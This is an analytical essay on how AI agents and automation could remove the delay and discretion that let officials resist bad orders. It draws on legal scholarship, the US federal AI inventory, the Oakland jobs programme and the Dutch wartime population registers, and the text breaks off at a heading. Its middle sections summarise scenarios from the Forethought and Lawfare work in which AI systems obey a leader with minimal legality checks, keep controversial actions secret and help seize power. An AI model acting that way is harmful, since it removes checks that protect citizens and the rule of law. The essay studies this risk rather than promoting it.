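# Automated policy execution and the loss of implementation slack in government

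## What implementation slack is and how automation could remove it

Implementation slack is the delay, discretion and dependence on many people that separate a government's order from its execution. After a president or minister signs an order, officials have to interpret it, write instructions, find money, change forms and apply the result to people. Each step takes time and leaves some room for judgement, and people who had no part in writing the order carry out most of them. Scholars of government have mostly treated this gap as a defect because it makes programmes arrive late or in a form nobody voted for. But an official who thinks an order is cruel or illegal can also use the gap to weaken it, often without telling anyone. Computers have narrowed the gap for decades. AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks of several steps with little or no human action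 in between, could narrow it much further. Lawyers and AI researchers have begun to ask what a government would be like without it.

### Delay, discretion and many hands

Suppose a city orders its housing office to end rent support for any tenant who fails to return a yearly income form within fourteen days. One caseworker thinks the rule will make sick and elderly people homeless. She raises no objection, but she delays the terminations by dealing with new applications first, and by the time she reaches them, half the missing forms have come in. The order does not say when the fourteen days begin, so she uses her discretion to count from the day the tenant confirms receiving the form. She can also rely on other people to slow the process, because her supervisor must countersign each termination, the finance section must stop the transfer, and a clerk must post the letter. She forwards the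 files without proof of delivery, knowing that her supervisor will send them back.

The caseworker is engaged in covert resistance, which means delaying, narrowing or defeating an order without openly refusing it. An official refuses openly when she objects on the record, resigns or brings a legal challenge. Open refusal shows her superiors whom to dismiss, but it also gives a court, a newspaper or a legislature something to act on. Covert resistance protects her but starts no public argument, and outsiders cannot distinguish it from overwork, which is often the real reason for the delay. A caseworker with four hundred files is slow whatever she thinks of the rule, and the delay protects tenants either way. A government may therefore remove slack simply to clear a backlog, without intending to stop resistance.

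Suppose the city buys software for the job. The program stores the date on which each form went out, checks for a reply on the fifteenth day and, if there is none, stops the payment and prints the letter. A caseworker can no longer delay a case by putting the file at the bottom of a pile. Somebody has decided once, for every tenant, what "fourteen days" means, and set it in the configuration, which is the settings, rules, prompts and thresholds that determine what an automated system does in every case. People still make decisions at a few control points, where an automated process cannot proceed until a human decides something. Somebody has to buy the software, configure it and give it access to the tenants' records. There may also be a sign-off, a formal approval without which the action may not proceed, and which often carries personal legal liability. Automation therefore raises the practical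 question of whether the few people at those points can do what a whole office of caseworkers, supervisors and clerks used to do, deliberately or not.

### From street-level to system-level bureaucracy

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), Michael Lipsky gave a name to the work of teachers, police officers and welfare staff, whose decisions about individuals add up to the policy the public experiences. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis traced how computers changed this work in two Dutch services, student grants and traffic fines. In a street-level bureaucracy, front-line staff decide cases. At the halfway stage, which they called screen-level, staff still handle each case, but a computer leads them through fixed fields. In a system-level bureaucracy, the system's designers have decided the cases in advance. For example, a camera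 records a speeding car, a computer matches the plate to an owner and issues the fine, and the remaining staff build the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

On this account, discretion passes to the lawyers, analysts and programmers who turn a statute into decision rules. Bovens and Zouridis worried about who supervises them, since the legislators who debated the statute will seldom look at the rules.

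Decisions about speeding and grant entitlement depend mostly on facts that fit in a database field. People still did the work that required reading a letter, weighing an excuse or drafting a memo, so that work kept its slack. Language models can process that kind of material too, which is why the newer literature covers the inner offices of government as well as fines and grants.

### The claim that AI agents remove slack

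*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture by a law professor and former junior attorney at the US Justice Department, begins with how weak presidents are inside their own branch of government. Nearly three million employees make more decisions than one person can follow. Career staff can delay, misread guidance or resist quietly, and many do not know what the president wants. The Supreme Court has moved towards the theory of the unitary executive, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone exercising it. But the power to fire the head of an agency gives the president little control over a wetlands permit handled four levels down.

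He offers his remedy as a warning. Every memo would go through a model trained on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts, which would score each recommendation against the president's predicted preferences. A president can attend to perhaps twenty or thirty issues, but the model could produce a presidential "opinion" on all the others, including organic food labels. From time to time, staff would show the president a sample of the decisions and correct the model where it had drifted.

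In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a later conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein described the model as an oracle that officials must consult before they may put a policy into effect. This arrangement keeps the officials and adds a step to their work, but it removes their discretion. Automating the decisions themselves removes delay and the need for many staff. Rozenshtein pointed here to rulings on individual cases (social security claims, immigration, import fees), which he guessed make up 99 percent of what the executive branch does by volume. He said a president might want to automate those rulings for efficiency and because the centre can then control them.

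Another argument in the lecture implies that slack in enforcement was part of what Congress enacted, because Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors and agencies would pursue serious violations and ignore most of the rest. If a single system finds every visa overstay and generates an enforcement action for each, the law becomes far more severe even though nobody has amended it.

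Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, an essay by a group of legal scholars, concentrates on what a government loses with the human subordinate. The scholars take over the lecture's five mechanisms of presidential power and credit them to one of their own number, so the two texts do not amount to independent testimony. Their additions concern motive, secrecy and time:

- Human subordinates have reasons to balk at an unlawful order. The law protects them from punishment at work if they refuse to break it, a later president may prosecute them if they comply, and they have consciences. An AI agent has none of these incentives by default, and the scholars expect developers to optimise it for obedience unless a law requires otherwise.
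- The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because soldiers or employees spoke up. Agencies will build AI systems to keep secrets, and officials may then prefer to give those systems their most controversial work.
- A court can forbid an action only while some of it still lies ahead. If agents finish first, the injured are left to seek remedies afterwards, which are harder to win against the federal government and may be worth little. The usual name for such an action is a fait accompli: one completed before a court or legislature can stop it, and costly or impossible to undo.

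The third item widens the idea of slack to include unintended effects. A slow caseworker gives her tenants time to find a lawyer, even if she doesn't mean to.

The most extreme version comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize power with AI. The study argues that even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to administer, which spreads power through a society, and that replacing those people with AI systems loyal to one leader would remove that need. In one of its scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems deployed throughout the executive branch. They prioritize presidential directives and check only minimally for legality. Officials resign and the press protests, but the president can carry on without the people who resigned. The argument therefore applies to open refusal as well as covert resistance, because a strike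 or a resignation puts pressure on a government only if the work then stops.

These writers disagree about how advanced the AI must be and whether it will obey by default. Rozenshtein says his argument does not require artificial general intelligence and that existing tools, or those of the next few years, are enough. The Forethought researchers say that all the risks they describe depend on AI much more advanced than that of April 2025, when they published. They differ partly because they address different subjects, since a president can tighten control over permits with far less advanced AI than it would take to replace an army. The Lawfare scholars treat obedience as the default, so they think Congress has to act to get anything else. The Forethought researchers expect real pressure to make government systems follow law and ethical norms, but fear that leaders will overcome it. They see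 existing safeguards worth defending, in particular the refusals that developers train into their models.

### What anyone has observed

Very little of this has happened. Rozenshtein's main real example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, emailed federal employees asking them to list their weekly accomplishments. In the lecture he said that DOGE had used AI to assess whether the work they described was mission critical. He was more careful in the conversation with Goldsmith, where he said that he was relying on press reports and did not know how far the team had got, and called the whole enterprise a shambles. The AI would also have been assessing descriptions of work, not doing the work itself. His better example of AI reducing the number of people needed is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that analyses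 video, where by his account twenty people with AI now match what took two thousand. But those people interpret images; they are not carrying out a contested order with fewer colleagues to object. The Lawfare scholars concede that the best AI systems have yet to transform how the executive branch functions.

Goldsmith, a law professor who specialises in presidential power, doubted the mechanism as well as the timing. He asked whether a model trained on Donald Trump's statements would have told a commander to hold fire before a second military strike on a boat off Venezuela, which Trump later said he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein granted that Trump's preferences are unstable, but argued that in routine decisions that no political appointee is watching, a model need only do better than the present arrangement. Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation, in which agencies bring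 up facts that the president did not know. Rozenshtein said he did not know whether it would still be needed. He then made a smaller claim, that AI continues a series of advances in information technology going back to Lincoln's telegraph, and that making the executive even ten percent more powerful would be a very big change. Goldsmith found this much easier to accept, and it is the version that the evidence supports. Even a ten percent increase would be worrying if it came from reducing the government's ability to delay.

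### The case for less slack, and the doubt that it disappears

Implementation slack can help or harm the people a policy affects. A caseworker's backlog can protect tenants from a harsh rule, but it can also keep a disabled applicant waiting a year for money that the legislature voted her. Voters elect governments to carry out policies, most of which are lawful, and officials who quietly decline to do so answer to nobody, because no court reviews a file that no one has opened. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* opens with the popular version of this complaint, that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire. Those who warn about the loss of slack accept much of the complaint. Rozenshtein expects AI to bring faster service and less bias, and he allows that a system that treats identical violations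 identically might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than millions of fallible officials do.

This objection defeats the idea that slack is good in itself, but not the more modest defence that slack works like insurance. The public puts up with queues and lost forms every day, and benefits only when a government orders something it should not. The automated office will always do better in a comparison of average performance, because the average day contains no such order. The value of slack therefore depends on whether officials actually use it to resist bad orders, and historical cases are better evidence of that than theory.

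A different reply is that slack moves rather than vanishes. Bovens and Zouridis argued that it moves to system designers. Goldsmith similarly argued that a sensible president would want parts of the oracle trained on the judgement of an expert secretary of defence, who might in turn prefer that of someone lower down, so some delegation would return. In the United States, many of the designers do not work for the government. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed AI uses for which agencies gave details of development.

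The administrators who inherit this slack, however, have more power to resist a policy than caseworkers had and are much easier to catch. A caseworker who bends the fourteen-day rule helps one tenant, and her supervisor may never notice. An administrator who changes "fourteen" to "thirty" helps every tenant in the city, but if the system keeps an audit log, it records who made the change and when. There are also far fewer administrators than caseworkers, so a determined superior has fewer people to persuade or replace.

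Existing software can also slow a change in policy because it is hard to replace or alter. As the title of the Examiner piece suggests, a government can't dismiss software that a service depends on as easily as it can dismiss a clerk. Changing an established system may take a contract amendment, new funding and months of testing, and Brookings notes that federal agencies begin to budget a year and a half before the fiscal year starts. Old code could therefore delay an incoming president's new policy more than old staff would. But this protects whatever the system already does, good or bad, and it delays only orders that need new code, not those that just change a number in an existing field. Language models probably reduce the protection further, since an administrator can change what they do by rewriting an instruction in ordinary English.

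### How far US agencies had gone by late 2026

US agencies have to publish most of their civilian uses of AI each year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House body that oversees them, combines the lists. The 2025 inventory, released in April 2026, contains 3,611 uses at 41 agencies. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuild of OMB's data file, gives the stage reached by all but 338 of the uses.

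| Stage | Uses | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| No stage given | 338 | 9% |

Fewer than a third were therefore in regular operation. The Examiner's figure of 1,818 uses "deployed or in pilot" matches the file only if entries that give no stage are included. Growth is harder to measure. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put it at 105 percent, from a 2024 count of 1,757. The final count for 2024 was 2,133, according to FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*, which makes the increase 69 percent. Some of the increase comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the agency had changed its reporting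 and not its strategy.

The inventory also leaves out the places where a loss of slack would matter most. It omits the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and Brookings adds that it does not account for what DOGE did. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) allows agencies to report ordinary commercial AI products in consolidated form instead of use by use.

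Agencies accepted the label "high-impact" for 445 of the listed uses. The label applies when AI output is the principal basis for a decision with serious effects on people. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that she found this test extremely narrow. If an official glances at the recommendation before approving it, an agency can say that the official was the basis. Of the 445 uses, agencies reported an established human failsafe for only 37 and one in progress for another 81. They left the field blank for 317. A blank does not mean that no failsafe exists, as AI Analytics cautions, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell whether anyone in the agency can stop the system.

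Government agencies were only beginning to adopt AI agents. The Department of Health and Human Services listed several "agentic" tools for 2025, but more than half of its AI uses were still in pilot or an earlier stage, FedScoop reported in *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’*. By autumn 2026 agencies could buy a platform for building and running autonomous agents through the government's central purchasing office, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform*. OpenAI claimed that over a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT, FedScoop reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*, but access to a chatbot is very different from having an agent that can act inside an agency's systems. On 5 November 2026 Amy Gleason, the administrator of the U.S. DOGE Service, said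 that staff at Health and Human Services and its Medicare agency could use models in a browser to compare documents but had no agent tools, MeriTalk reported. She blamed a culture that dislikes risk, as well as security reviews, procurement and a shortage of technical staff, which were much the same obstacles that Brookings had found in the spring. The delays these obstacles caused are an example of the implementation slack that agents might remove.

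Staff cuts, however, push agencies toward removing human checks. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quoted Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Agriculture Department, who said that his agency no longer had the people to keep a human in the loop. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and under continuous monitoring. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection disagreed at the same event. One official's remark is not a policy, but Rojas described how slack could be lost without an all-knowing system or a deliberate plan. An agency loses staff, turns to automation to cope, and has nobody left to check what the automation does.

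### Four questions for every case

A count of AI uses cannot show whether slack has gone, since a system that ends people's benefits and one that sorts the post each add one to the total. Individual cases can show it, including some from before computers. Four questions make them comparable, from a jobs programme in Oakland in 1966 to the dispute of 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic:

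1. What human step did the government remove or keep? The answer locates the control points, if any were left.
2. Who could have refused? A person counts only if the action needed that person's work, access or signature.
3. Could they have done so unseen? If so, covert resistance was still possible; if not, anyone who objected had to refuse openly and take the consequences.
4. What stopped or reversed the action, and how fast? A court that rules after the money has gone or the person has left the country may win the argument and change nothing.

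## Oakland, 1966–1973: how many agreements a policy needs

In 1966 the United States government set out to create jobs in Oakland, California. It had the money and little opposition, but five years later it had very little to show for the effort. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky, two political scientists at Berkeley, explained the failure by counting the agreements needed for the work to proceed. Their arithmetic shows how a long chain of approvals can stop a programme with wide support. It also gives a rough measure of how much protection against bad orders is lost when software shortens the chain.

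### A programme with few enemies

The programme belonged to the Economic Development Administration (EDA), which Congress created in 1965 to help places with persistent unemployment. Officials in Washington feared that Oakland would riot next, after Watts in Los Angeles. Wicker (1973) pointed out in *Implementation*, a magazine review of the book, that Oakland also had a very able city manager, competent department heads and a port known worldwide for handling containers. Within months the EDA had committed more than $20 million to public works and business loans.

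One of the main projects was an aircraft hangar. The EDA would pay the Port of Oakland to build it, the Port would lease it to the airline World Airways, and World would hire long-term unemployed people, most of them from racial minorities. The EDA announced that its spending in the city would produce 3,000 jobs.

World objected to any contract that let the EDA take money back if the hiring fell short, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than planned and asked the EDA to pay the difference. The EDA used the request to press World for firmer promises on hiring, then turned the Port down early in 1969. Construction stalled in the meantime, and World replaced its hiring plan with one that promised fewer jobs for minorities. World, the EDA, a California state department and units inside two federal departments all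 had to agree to the training scheme. They reviewed it for almost two years, until the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare vetoed it. The hangar's architects did not get their contracts until mid-1971.

By then the EDA had spent about $10 million and created perhaps a hundred jobs, few of which went to the people it meant to help. Outsiders could easily have missed this. Wicker recalled a 1968 book by the EDA's own representative in Oakland that seemed to show a major success.

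Pressman and Wildavsky, whose study drew on hundreds of interviews over four years, wrote that the causes of the Oakland program's problems "were of a prosaic and everyday character" (quoted in *The EDA in Oakland*, O'Toole's 2011 essay on the book's influence). They found no saboteur. Many separate bodies had to give their approval, and people had to reach agreements and then keep them. The book called this the complexity of joint action. Wicker, who lived in Oakland, was harsher and wrote of "petty jealousies" between agencies. O'Toole admires the case study but thinks its writers exaggerated their originality and fitted the theory to the story afterwards.

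In Oakland, people still carried out every step, and several bodies could refuse. One did so openly by vetoing the training scheme. The rest of the damage came from bargaining and review, and an official who secretly wanted the programme to fail could easily have gone unnoticed among the others. Oakland's unemployed bore the harm that all this slack caused.

### Seventy clearances

A clearance point is a step at which a separate person or body must agree before a policy can go on. Pressman and Wildavsky listed 30 decision points in the Oakland programme, many of which needed the agreement of several participants, for a total of 70 clearances. They then asked how likely it was that all 70 would be granted. If each of *n* clearances has a probability *p* of being granted, and no decision affects any other, the probability that all are granted is *p*^*n*.

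| Chance of agreement at each clearance | All 70 agree | All 70 agree, as the book prints it | All 5 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 49% | 49% | 95% |
| 95% | 2.8% | 0.4% | 77% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 59% |

A programme can therefore be very likely to pass each step and still be almost certain to fail. If each clearance has a 95 percent chance of success, fourteen are enough to bring the programme's chance below one half. The book's printed table wrongly gives the programme's overall chance in the 95 percent row as 0.00395. The formula gives 0.0276, which is about seven times higher but still very low.

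The choice of *p* is a more serious problem. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) reviewed the evidence for the book's range of probabilities and concluded that the range had no empirical basis. He also concluded that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies. The formula shows how the result depends on the number of people who must agree, but not how likely a real official is to agree.

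It also leaves out delay, which was much of the trouble the clearances caused in Oakland. The hangar eventually got its architects. If each clearance takes three weeks and has to wait for the one before, 70 of them take 210 weeks, or about four years, even if nobody refuses.

Now suppose that software does most of the work and only five people still have to agree. One interprets the order, another approves the purchase of the software, and the other three configure it, give it access to the records and sign off on the result. Each person is still 95 percent likely to agree, but the chance that all of them do rises from 2.8 percent to 77 percent because there are fewer of them. At three weeks each, the five clearances take less than four months.

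Software could not have shortened the Oakland chain by that much, though. World Airways, the Port and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare were separate bodies with their own powers, and a program run by the EDA could not have agreed on their behalf. Automation removes steps most easily when one agency already holds the records and makes the payments, as when it stops a benefit or cancels a grant. Stopping a payment usually takes fewer outside agreements than building a hangar, so the orders that software can speed up most had fewer outside checks to begin with.

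### The same sum for refusal

Pressman and Wildavsky wanted programmes to succeed, so they treated every clearance as a risk, but each clearance is also a chance for someone to refuse an unlawful order. If each official refuses with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* officials refuses is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. Even if each official refuses only one time in a hundred, the chance of at least one refusal is about 51 percent in a chain of 70 officials, compared with about 3 percent in a chain of three.

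Three people could give the same protection as the 70 only if each of them refused about 21 percent of the time. That rate may be more realistic than it sounds, because the person who signs off a whole programme sees all of it, while a clerk sees only one file. The person signing off may also be personally liable if the programme turns out to be illegal, and an engineer or lawyer may have to follow professional rules as well. But the agency head often fills these posts, and is unlikely to choose people who refuse one order in five.

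Needing 70 agreements also has an advantage that the formula leaves out, because delays are harder to trace. The director of a programme that is running a year late may not be able to say who is holding it up if it needs 70 agreements, but she can find out in an afternoon if it needs three.

### Officials in series and caseworkers in parallel

The formula for refusal applies to officials who work in series, where a policy must pass through every one of them. A single refusal blocks everything, as the veto of the training scheme did. Most caseworkers work in parallel, each with her own files, so when one refuses, her colleagues carry on with theirs.

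Suppose a housing office has 100 caseworkers, each with 100 tenants whose rent support the city wants to end. If each caseworker has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one will refuse is more than 99 percent. But on average the office will still end support for 9,500 of the 10,000 tenants, and for more if the supervisor hands the refusers' files to someone else.

So the size of a civil service is a poor guide to how well it can resist. Many of the US government's nearly three million employees work in parallel, processing claims or inspecting goods, and if a few thousand of them refused, nearly all the work would still get done. Refusal in parallel work still helps the 500 tenants who keep their support, and it can give a lawyer or journalist identical cases with different outcomes to compare.

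Real offices combine the two arrangements. The caseworkers work in parallel, but all their files may pass through one finance section before any payment stops. If the head of that section refuses, she protects all 10,000 tenants, which no caseworker could do alone.

Automation replaces the caseworkers with a system that one administrator configures, so everything it does depends on her. Suppose she has the same 5 percent chance of refusing as each caseworker had. The average number of tenants protected is still 500, but there is now a one-in-twenty chance that every tenant is protected, and otherwise none are. Under the old arrangement, some tenants would almost always have been protected. Automation can therefore make a single refusal protect many more tenants while making it much more likely that nobody refuses.

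### Second attempts, bundles and bandwagons

In *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982), Elinor Bowen addressed the question of how any federal programme could work if the odds were as bad as *Implementation* suggested. She kept the probability theory but dropped the assumption that each clearance is independent of the others and gets only one attempt. Without that assumption, programmes were much more likely to succeed.

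The simplest change is to allow repeated requests. An official who refuses at first may agree after a telephone call and a redraft. If each request has a 95 percent chance of approval and the programme's backers can ask twice, they will get each clearance 99.75 percent of the time. Over 70 clearances, that raises the chance of success from 2.8 percent to about 84 percent, and a third try raises it to 99 percent. The calculation assumes that repeat requests have the same odds as the first, which is optimistic if the official had a good reason to refuse.

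Bowen also described how backers can package clearances together. If they sort the 70 clearances into ten bundles, each with a 95 percent chance of approval, the whole programme has a 60 percent chance of success. Backers can also start a bandwagon, because people agree more readily to something that others have already approved. If the first ten clearances have a 95 percent chance each and the remaining sixty have a 99.9 percent chance each, the programme has a 56 percent chance of success.

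Her other tactic was to drop the parts of the policy that people object to. Something close to this happened in Oakland, where the EDA settled for a hiring plan instead of an enforceable promise, the training scheme died, and the hangar went forward without much of what had justified it. Under the formula, a completed hangar would count as a success, even though the programme was meant to employ people.

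All these tactics work just as well for a harmful order. A minister can change one paragraph of a refused instruction and send it back. Automation also bundles decisions, since one approval of a configuration covers every case. An official at the end of a short chain may take the signatures above hers as proof that someone has already checked the law, when each of the other signers may have assumed the same.

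### Why refusals come together

Bowen's correction also applies to the calculation for refusal, because officials in the same government do not decide independently. They read the same legal advice and newspapers, and they watch what happens to colleagues who object. Ten more people may refuse after one public resignation, or stay silent after one dismissal.

In the extreme case, all 70 officials think exactly alike, so they agree to the same 99 orders out of a hundred and refuse the same one. Each official still refuses 1 percent of the time, but the chance that somebody refuses a given order is now also 1 percent, compared with 51 percent in the independent model, because the other 69 officials refuse only what the first would refuse.

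An average refusal rate across all orders does not show how often officials refuse a bad one, which is the rate that matters. Suppose each official in a chain refuses a routine order one time in a thousand and a plainly unlawful one 20 percent of the time. A chain of 70 people then blocks about 7 percent of routine orders and practically every unlawful one. A chain of three blocks only 0.3 percent of routine orders, which is a real gain in efficiency, but it stops just 49 percent of unlawful ones.

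Even this estimate probably overstates the resistance in both chains, because it assumes that officials act independently once the order has arrived. Fear can spread through an office of 70 as well as an office of three, but three people are easier to frighten because a leader can speak to each of them in person.

### Replacing the person who refuses

A refusal at a control point lasts only as long as the person who made it stays in the post. If her superior can replace her, he gets another attempt, like the backers in Bowen's model. If each holder has a 20 percent chance of refusing, the chance that two in a row refuse is 4 percent, and the chance that three do is 0.8 percent. Even in an unusually stubborn profession where half the members would refuse, three in a row would do so only one time in eight. These figures overstate the chance of repeated refusal, because the superior does not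 have to pick replacements at random and can ask candidates beforehand what they would do.

An open refusal may achieve something even when the superior overcomes it, provided that people hear of it in time and someone can still undo the action. On 20 October 1973, the year *Implementation* came out, President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. The next in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order the same evening. The two refusals delayed the dismissal by only a few hours, but they were public, and the anger was so great that Nixon had to accept a new special prosecutor within two weeks.

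When a policy needs the agreement of only a few people, a government has fewer people to replace if they refuse. In 2025, the US government quickly replaced officials who could block its policies at the Treasury and the Social Security Administration with more willing ones. The law can slow such replacements by requiring that appointees have a rare qualification or that another body consent to the appointment.

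The strongest control points belong to people whom the government giving the order cannot replace. The EDA could not dismiss the managers of World Airways or the officials at Health, Education, and Welfare. It could have looked for another airline, but it would have had to restart many of the negotiations.

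## The Netherlands and France, 1940–1944: population registers and the officials who kept them

In 1941 the German occupiers of the Netherlands and France's collaborationist Vichy government both set out to record which residents were Jewish. Each depended on a civil servant who already ran population records. Jacobus Lentz, head of the Dutch inspectorate of population registers, did the work with great care. René Carmille, head of the French statistical service, belonged to the resistance and died in a concentration camp. Some writers credit him with sabotaging the count of Jews from inside. The Nazis and their helpers killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands and about a quarter of those in France. This difference may not show how much one well-placed official can do, because the French police had their own files and historians disagree about how much any register affected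 who survived.

### What each tool did

To deport a family, the police had to learn that it was Jewish, find its address and go there to arrest its members. If the family had fled, the police had to recognise members who were using false names. The planners also wanted to know how many people they had to move. Three tools made different parts of this work faster.

A population register showed officials where people lived. Dutch municipalities had to keep one from 1850, according to Tammes's *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden* (2009), a study of whether registration made it easier to kill Jews. From 1938 each resident had an individual card. Residents had to report every move or marriage to the town hall, where a clerk updated the card. The system had peaceful purposes. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001), a survey of how states have misused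 population data, quotes the national director of statistics, who wrote in 1938 that the system would follow each person "from cradle to grave" and simplify municipal administration. It also let the police look up a person's address instead of searching the city.

Identity cards let police check people's identities in the street. From April 1941 every Dutch person aged 15 or over had to have one, with a photograph, a fingerprint and a unique number, and officials later stamped a large J on the cards of Jews, according to Anne Frank House's *The Dutch government makes carrying an identity card compulsory*. Lentz designed the card, which Jewish Cultural Quarter's *Identity Cards and Forgeries* describes as harder to forge than that of any other occupied European country. Even a good forgery could fail, because Lentz's inspectorate in The Hague kept a receipt for every card, with another copy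 of the photograph and the holder's signature. A policeman who had doubts could ask the inspectorate to compare the card with the receipt.

To count people with punch cards, a clerk read each completed form and punched a hole in a card for each answer, in the column reserved for that question. A sorting machine then read one column at a time and dropped the cards into separate pockets, and a tabulator added them up and printed the totals. An office could count all the bakers in a region, or pull out their cards, in a fraction of the time that clerks would need. The machines could read only holes, so finding an answer that nobody had punched meant reading the paper forms one by one.

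With these tools, the Germans still needed policemen to go to the address and make the arrest, and they needed informers or luck to find anyone who had left.

### Lentz and the registration of 1941

The occupiers first planned to have municipalities compile a separate list of Jewish residents from their existing registers, without requiring Jews to do anything. Tammes found that Lentz raised two objections. The cards recorded whether a person belonged to a Jewish congregation, but the Germans wanted to know about grandparents, and tracing those through older records would take years. He also warned that the security police lacked the expertise to keep such a list in order. The Germans dropped the plan, and in January 1941 they issued Regulation 6/1941, which ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to report to the town hall and fill in a form.

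Lentz used his expertise to remove the delay from a job that would otherwise have taken the Germans years. An official who wanted to protect people could have resisted covertly by keeping quiet and letting them begin. The risk would have been very small, because nobody could have proved that he foresaw the delay. Lentz then drafted the detailed instructions and chased municipalities that were late with their forms. Kenyon College's *Jacobus L. Lentz to Mayors and Commissioners of Municipalities* describes one such letter, in which he complained that the missing forms prevented him from getting a correct overview.

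Almost everyone obeyed. Many Jews assumed the authorities could find the information anyway, in government files or congregation records. *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (Croes, 2006) gives a total of 160,820 registrations, including 140,001 people whom the Nazis counted as full Jews, mostly those with three or four Jewish grandparents. Clerks marked these people's cards in the municipal registers and clipped a small tab to the top of each, so that anyone opening a drawer could spot them immediately.

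The registration also depended on the mayors of 1,050 municipalities. Any of them could have refused, but a refusal would have protected only the Jews of one town. Tammes went through the surviving correspondence and found no municipality that sabotaged the work. Only 4 percent of the municipalities concerned had sent in their results by the deadline of 24 February, because many people had waited until the last few days to register, some receipts arrived late from the printer, and at least three town halls did not subscribe to the gazette that carried the instructions. Three-quarters had reported a month later, and all but twelve of the 1,050 had done so by early May, so ordinary slack delayed the registration by about two months.

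Lentz's office also made it difficult for clerks to resist by filling in forms badly on purpose. It returned faulty forms with a standard sheet that let his staff tick any of eleven kinds of error, and 324 of the 526 municipalities that had sent forms received such complaints. Amsterdam had to clarify forms that were hard to read. One determined official at the centre had thus removed much of the discretion that officials in a thousand town halls might have used.

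Lentz then hired a Hollerith punch-card machine to process and count the forms. His office also made two card indexes of Jews from the forms, with the help of twenty-five typists from the Jewish Council, the body through which the Germans gave orders to the Jewish population. One index went to the Zentralstelle, the German office in Amsterdam that selected people for deportation. The typed cards, which gave names and addresses, were more useful for finding people than the machine's totals.

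The typing took months, and the German security police did not wait. According to Croes, they bypassed Lentz and ordered municipalities, province by province, to hand over their own lists of Jewish residents. In 1942 they demanded lists again, because people had moved and only the local registers had the new addresses. Most Dutch Jews then received a summons by post at their registered address or were taken from it by the police.

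Jews married to non-Jews could escape deportation, and a count of the 1941 forms suggested that there were 18,886 of them. The inspectorate thought this figure too high. In September 1942 the Germans made everyone who claimed such a marriage declare it again, and by late November only about 9,500 had done so. Tammes suggests that without the count the Germans might never have noticed how many people claimed such marriages, and that thousands more might have qualified for exemption.

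### Two attacks on the files

On the night of 27 March 1943, a resistance group around the artist Willem Arondéus, disguised as Dutch policemen, broke into the Amsterdam population register and blew up its filing cabinets. Yad Vashem says the group wanted to destroy the information about Jews whom the Germans meant to deport, and to stop the police from checking its forged identity cards against the register. Part of the building burned down, but only 15 percent of the data was completely lost, according to Anne Frank House's *The resistance attacks the population register of Amsterdam*. TracesOfWar's *Raid on the Population Registry of Amsterdam* records that somebody betrayed the attackers and that the Germans executed twelve people for their part in the attack.

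After the attack, nobody could use the archive properly for a long time, and civil servants in contact with the resistance took advantage of the confusion to insert false information. This probably mattered as much as the fire, because a false card could satisfy officials who would have been suspicious of a missing one and looked for a copy. The clerks could make these changes safely only because the attack gave them cover, and most of the attackers died for carrying it out.

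The inspectorate kept its central archive of identity card receipts in Kleykamp, a mansion in The Hague. A forger with an accomplice in a town hall could change the municipal card to match his forgery, but anyone who checked the receipt in The Hague could still detect it. The Dutch underground therefore asked London for an air raid. TracesOfWar's *Airraid on Kleykamp* reports that the underground argued it could forge the municipal registers and make many people legal once the central archive was gone. Six British aircraft hit the building on the afternoon of 11 April 1944.

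The bombs killed 59 employees. According to Anne Frank House, some of the staff had already been tampering with documents to defeat the checks, and the people who had asked for the raid did not know this. These saboteurs, some of whom were among the dead, had to keep their resistance secret from the Germans, so their own side could not know about it either.

Both attacks came late for most Dutch Jews. Deportations had begun in July 1942, and by the spring of 1943 the Germans had transported most of those they would deport. The Kleykamp raid destroyed most of the original registration forms, but by then the Zentralstelle had held its own index for years. The raid was more useful to people in hiding and to the resistance, who still needed false papers.

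### Carmille and the eleventh column

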